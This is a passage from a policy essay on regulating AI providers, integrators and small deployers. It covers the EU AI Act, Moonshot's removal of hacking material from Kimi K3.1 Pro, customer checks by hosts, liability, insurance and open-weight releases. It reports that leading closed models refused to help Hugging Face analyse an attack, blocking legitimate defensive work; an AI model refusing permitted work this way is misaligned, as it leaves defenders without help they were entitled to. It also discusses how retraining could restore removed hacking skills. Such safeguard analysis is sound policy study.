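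The original supplier must then help by sharing its documentation and the system's known failures, and by giving access for testing. But the law excuses a supplier that has clearly said its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An integrator could avoid having to help the clinic by putting one such sentence in its terms of sale, which the clinic might never read. A regulator could reasonably expect the integrator to build in a safeguard as well, such as passing every message about chest pain to a member of staff.

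Foreign developers can shift their duties in a similar way. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that if a developer explicitly excludes use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. That company could have only three people, and it would have to document training it had no part in.

### What can the Commission do to a provider?

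Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and commission independent evaluations, which Lawfare reports may include access to source code. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that these powers apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

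The limit on fines is never below €15 million, however small the provider (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A model developer with an annual turnover of €30 million could therefore in theory be fined half of it, while one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most 3%. The Commission is unlikely to fine a small company that much, but the difference gives some support to the worry that AI rules favour the largest firms.

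The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or withdraw its model. The provider of one of the most advanced models can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. This could fix a problem within weeks instead of years, if somebody later checks whether the company kept its commitments.

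Integrators may notice a provider's failures before the Commission does. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a confidential channel for integrators to report providers. An integrator whose whole product depends on one provider may still hesitate to report that provider.

Rules for model providers also don't remove the need for national regulators. The same notice sets out who enforces the Act's bans and its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose maker also built the underlying model and systems on the largest online platforms. National authorities handle most others. So a national authority is usually responsible for an agent that an integrator builds for a clinic on another company's model. Many EU governments were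 late in naming their authorities.

### Taking hacking lessons out of a model

A provider can also try to make a model less dangerous no matter who runs it. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

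The model now fails twice as many of the test's tasks, 19% instead of 9.5%. But it is still far better at hacking than the version it replaced. Without the curbs, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points, and the curbs took back 9.5 of them:

9.5 ÷ 57.5 = about 17%

The other 83% of the improvement probably came from skills that honest programmers also want, such as reading unfamiliar code and working through a long task. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with much more training on practical tasks across hundreds of fields. A developer can leave out training on breaking into computers, but a model that is good at finding mistakes in software will find some that attackers can exploit.

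Ordinary users don't seem to have lost much. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The unfiltered version's score on the same test would show more clearly how much filtering reduced performance.

How easily someone could undo the change matters more, and a single hacking score can't measure that. Anyone with the weights could train the model on the missing material. Researchers could test this by giving a skilled team $10,000 to restore the lost ability. If the team got the score back to 90%, the removal would still stop amateurs but would hardly slow a well-funded criminal group. Knowing which tasks the model now fails would also help, because losing the most dangerous tenth of its abilities reduces the danger more than losing the easiest tenth.

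Moonshot put the model online first and promised to release the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. During such a gap, outsiders can test a model while its developer can still change it or withhold the weights. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme that gives the government up to 30 days with some advanced models before release, according to ComplexDiscovery. If a similar programme were compulsory for open-weight models, small deployers would only have to wait a short time for the weights.

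Built-in safeguards can also hinder defenders against cyberattacks. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack. ComplexDiscovery reports that leading American closed models refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model. Removing hacking knowledge from a model, as Moonshot did, could cause a similar problem for a small security firm. A clinic would lose nothing from the removal, but its patients would gain little, because it would not make the model better at recognising medical problems such as a heart attack.

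### Asking hosts to know their customers

Most small firms have to rent machines to run the largest open-weight models, so hosting companies have some power over models that the developer can no longer control. A government could require hosting companies to identify their customers, as banks must, to watch for signs of misuse, and to close the accounts of those who break the rules.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained very large models. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later. Teichmann notes that President Trump then revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, on which part of the proposal rested. The rule was about foreign threats, so it would not have given regulators any information about American clinics.

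Checking a customer's name may not reveal who is using the machines. In July 2026 a White House official alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips through a data centre in Thailand. If that is true, the name on the contract probably did little to identify the user. A trucking owner who registers a company in a daughter's name exploits the same weakness.

Monitoring would catch more, but it would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a host has 100,000 customers, of whom 10 are planning attacks. Its software flags 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

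attackers flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9

honest customers flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to an attacker. If the host closed them all automatically, about a thousand honest businesses could lose a service they depend on. A small company may be less likely than a large one to have a second supplier or a lawyer. So a duty to monitor should come with human review and a quick appeal, though these would raise the host's costs and eventually its prices.

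Medical and legal customers also object because the host would have to read confidential messages. The host could instead record only how much computing each customer used. Those records might reveal that someone was training a large model, but not that a scheduling agent was missing emergencies, because it uses the same amount of computing as one that catches them. Hosts are therefore better placed to stop deliberate misuse than ordinary carelessness.

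If only the biggest hosts have to check their customers, customers with something to hide will move to smaller hosts. A model's developer could help by requiring every host to make these checks as a condition of its licence. Moonshot already requires large resellers of Kimi K3 to sign an agreement, which could include customer checks. But a developer has little commercial reason to ask for them, and small hosts might ignore the licence.

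### Should deployers or their agents have to register?

A regulator could instead keep a list of everyone who uses AI. The EU will have a public database where most providers of high-risk systems must register their products. Public bodies that deploy these systems must also register, but private clinics do not have to.

A complete register of deployers would be very large. The United States has roughly six million businesses with employees, and a fifth of them use AI. If all of those registered, the list would have about 1.2 million names, 50% more than FMCSA's register of active carriers. Many would be businesses that use AI only to edit emails. FMCSA struggled to keep its own list accurate even though every carrier on it runs trucks or buses on public roads.

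It would make more sense to register only uses that could seriously hurt someone, and to have integrators send in their customer lists so that clinics have no form to fill in. The register would miss clinics that set up their own agents, but a health authority could ask about those agents when it renews a clinic's licence.

Researchers have also proposed giving AI agents identity numbers. An agent would present its number when it contacted a website or a person, and anyone it harmed could use the number to trace the deployer, much as a crash victim can look up the USDOT number on the side of a truck. This would work even for an agent built on a downloaded model, because the number belongs to the agent and not to the model's developer. A criminal would leave the number off unless websites turned away agents without one. If numbers were easy to replace, a careless deployer could also abandon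 a bad record by getting a new number, as chameleon carriers do.

### Suing the supplier

A supplier can be held liable without any inspection. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, instead of the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

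Workday argued that the employers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let *Mobley v. Workday* go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated, and the company denies that it did.

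A case like this can succeed where a case against one small employer would fail for lack of evidence, because the supplier may have records on millions of applicants. But employers use the same scores differently. If one employer automatically rejects low scorers and another reads every application, it would be unfair to hold Workday equally responsible for both.

Teichmann observes that American law puts most of the responsibility on deployers, who use contracts to make their suppliers provide audits and pay for any lawsuits. A bank can negotiate such terms, but a clinic that signs up on a website usually has to accept the supplier's terms, which may make the clinic pay instead. If a court holds the supplier directly responsible, the victim's claim does not depend on that contract, although the supplier may still try to recover the money from the clinic.

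The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon give some victims a simpler claim. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and, as Teichmann notes, explicitly includes software and AI. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If a defect seems likely but the technology makes it too difficult to prove, a court can presume it exists.

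If the patient with chest pain had a heart attack while waiting for an appointment, they could sue the integrator under the directive as the manufacturer of the agent, and perhaps the model provider as the maker of a faulty component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's European representative can be liable. The court would still have to decide whether one missed emergency makes an agent defective. Every agent and every receptionist will miss some emergencies, so the answer may depend on what the integrator promised and how well rival products perform.

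The directive leaves gaps where small deployers most need help. It exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, so a clinic that builds its own agent from such a model may have no upstream supplier to share liability with. A firm that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. The directive also doesn't require integrators to carry insurance, so a small one may be unable to pay the damages it owes.

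The directive also does not cover a clinic that used a sound product carelessly. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to show that a breach of the AI Act caused an injury, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims of a careless clinic must therefore rely on national law.

### Will insurers check what regulators can't?

An insurer can afford to test a product that many clinics share. If a thorough test of a scheduling agent costs €40,000, a single clinic would not pay for it, but an integrator with 400 customers could spread the cost across them at €100 each. The insurer could then refuse cover until the integrator fixed any serious faults, or charge less for an agent that sends doubtful messages to a human.

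But shared faults also make AI difficult to insure. Suppose each of the 400 clinics has a 0.1% chance a year of a €500,000 claim. The average total cost is then €200,000 a year. If the claims are independent, the total should exceed three claims, or €1.5 million, less than once in a thousand years. If one fault causes a claim at every clinic in the same year, the total is €200 million.

Some insurers have responded by avoiding the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to general liability policies that excludes claims arising from generative AI. A small business that renews its policy without reading the changes could lose cover for these claims without knowing it. Other companies have begun to sell insurance specifically for AI agents, and they require an audit.

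A government could require integrators to buy such insurance, as Congress did for truckers. The minimum coverage should rise with prices, which the trucking minimum has not done. The requirement would cover products built on downloaded models as well as online ones, but it would not cover a tool that a clinic built itself unless the clinic also had to insure. The cost would fall hardest on new integrators, because insurers have few past claims to use in setting a fair premium. A government might therefore start by requiring insurance only for uses that can injure people, and not for newsletter software.

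### Should governments restrict open-weight models?

Most of these methods weaken once a model is free to download, so some people want to stop the most dangerous models from being released that way. The argument intensified in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 online on 16 July and published its weights eleven days later. Between those dates, a White House official accused the company of secretly training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot denied this, and some researchers doubted that it would have had time. The US Treasury Secretary said sanctions were possible.

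Nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump on 22 July asking him not to ban Chinese open-weight models. They argued that a ban would raise costs for small companies and entrench a few large American suppliers. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive published a letter from 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, that opposed "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google soon signed too, and the letter eventually had more than 230 signatories, according to dri.es.

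Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Meta has published several of its own. But the signatories' argument about competition doesn't depend on their motives. A clinic that can switch to a downloaded model is less exposed to price rises, and a regulator can more easily suspend a supplier whose customers can leave.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never supported a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He rejected the claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted tighter export controls on advanced chips, action against companies that copy models on a large scale, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models, so it also has a commercial interest.

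The two sides disagree less than it seemed, and much depends on what the tests would require. An open-weight model can pass a test before release, but its developer can't meet duties that depend on controlling it afterwards. A rule that includes such duties can therefore in effect ban open release without mentioning it. Nobel and colleagues point to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its safety certificates would have included duties of this kind.

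Buytaert would normally allow models to be published and put duties on whoever still has control. Developers would test their models, sites that distribute them would check where the files came from, and companies that build products would decide what an agent may do without human approval. He compares this with road safety, where car makers must meet standards, drivers need licences and bars can be liable for serving drunk customers.

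Even Buytaert, who firmly favours open weights, would block a release in extreme cases. He would ask whether the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and whether blocking it would really reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but thought one would come. He takes the possibility seriously because publication may be the last moment when anyone can prevent the harm.

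Blocking a release is hardest to justify when the developer is abroad. The US government can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model. ComplexDiscovery explains that sanctions could restrict Americans' dealings with the company, while adding it to the Commerce Department's Entity List would mainly limit what Americans could export to it. Neither measure would delete the copies already in use. The EU can order a foreign provider to withdraw a model, but a company with no staff, property or sales in Europe has little reason to obey or pay a fine.

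A ban on using foreign models would mainly restrict businesses that obey the law. On Raschka's December figures, the best model American firms could legally download would be 84 days further behind closed models than the best Chinese one. A clinic would lose little, although it might have to pay more. An attacker could keep using the Chinese model, while the clinic's software suppliers could not legally use it to look for weaknesses before the attacker found them.
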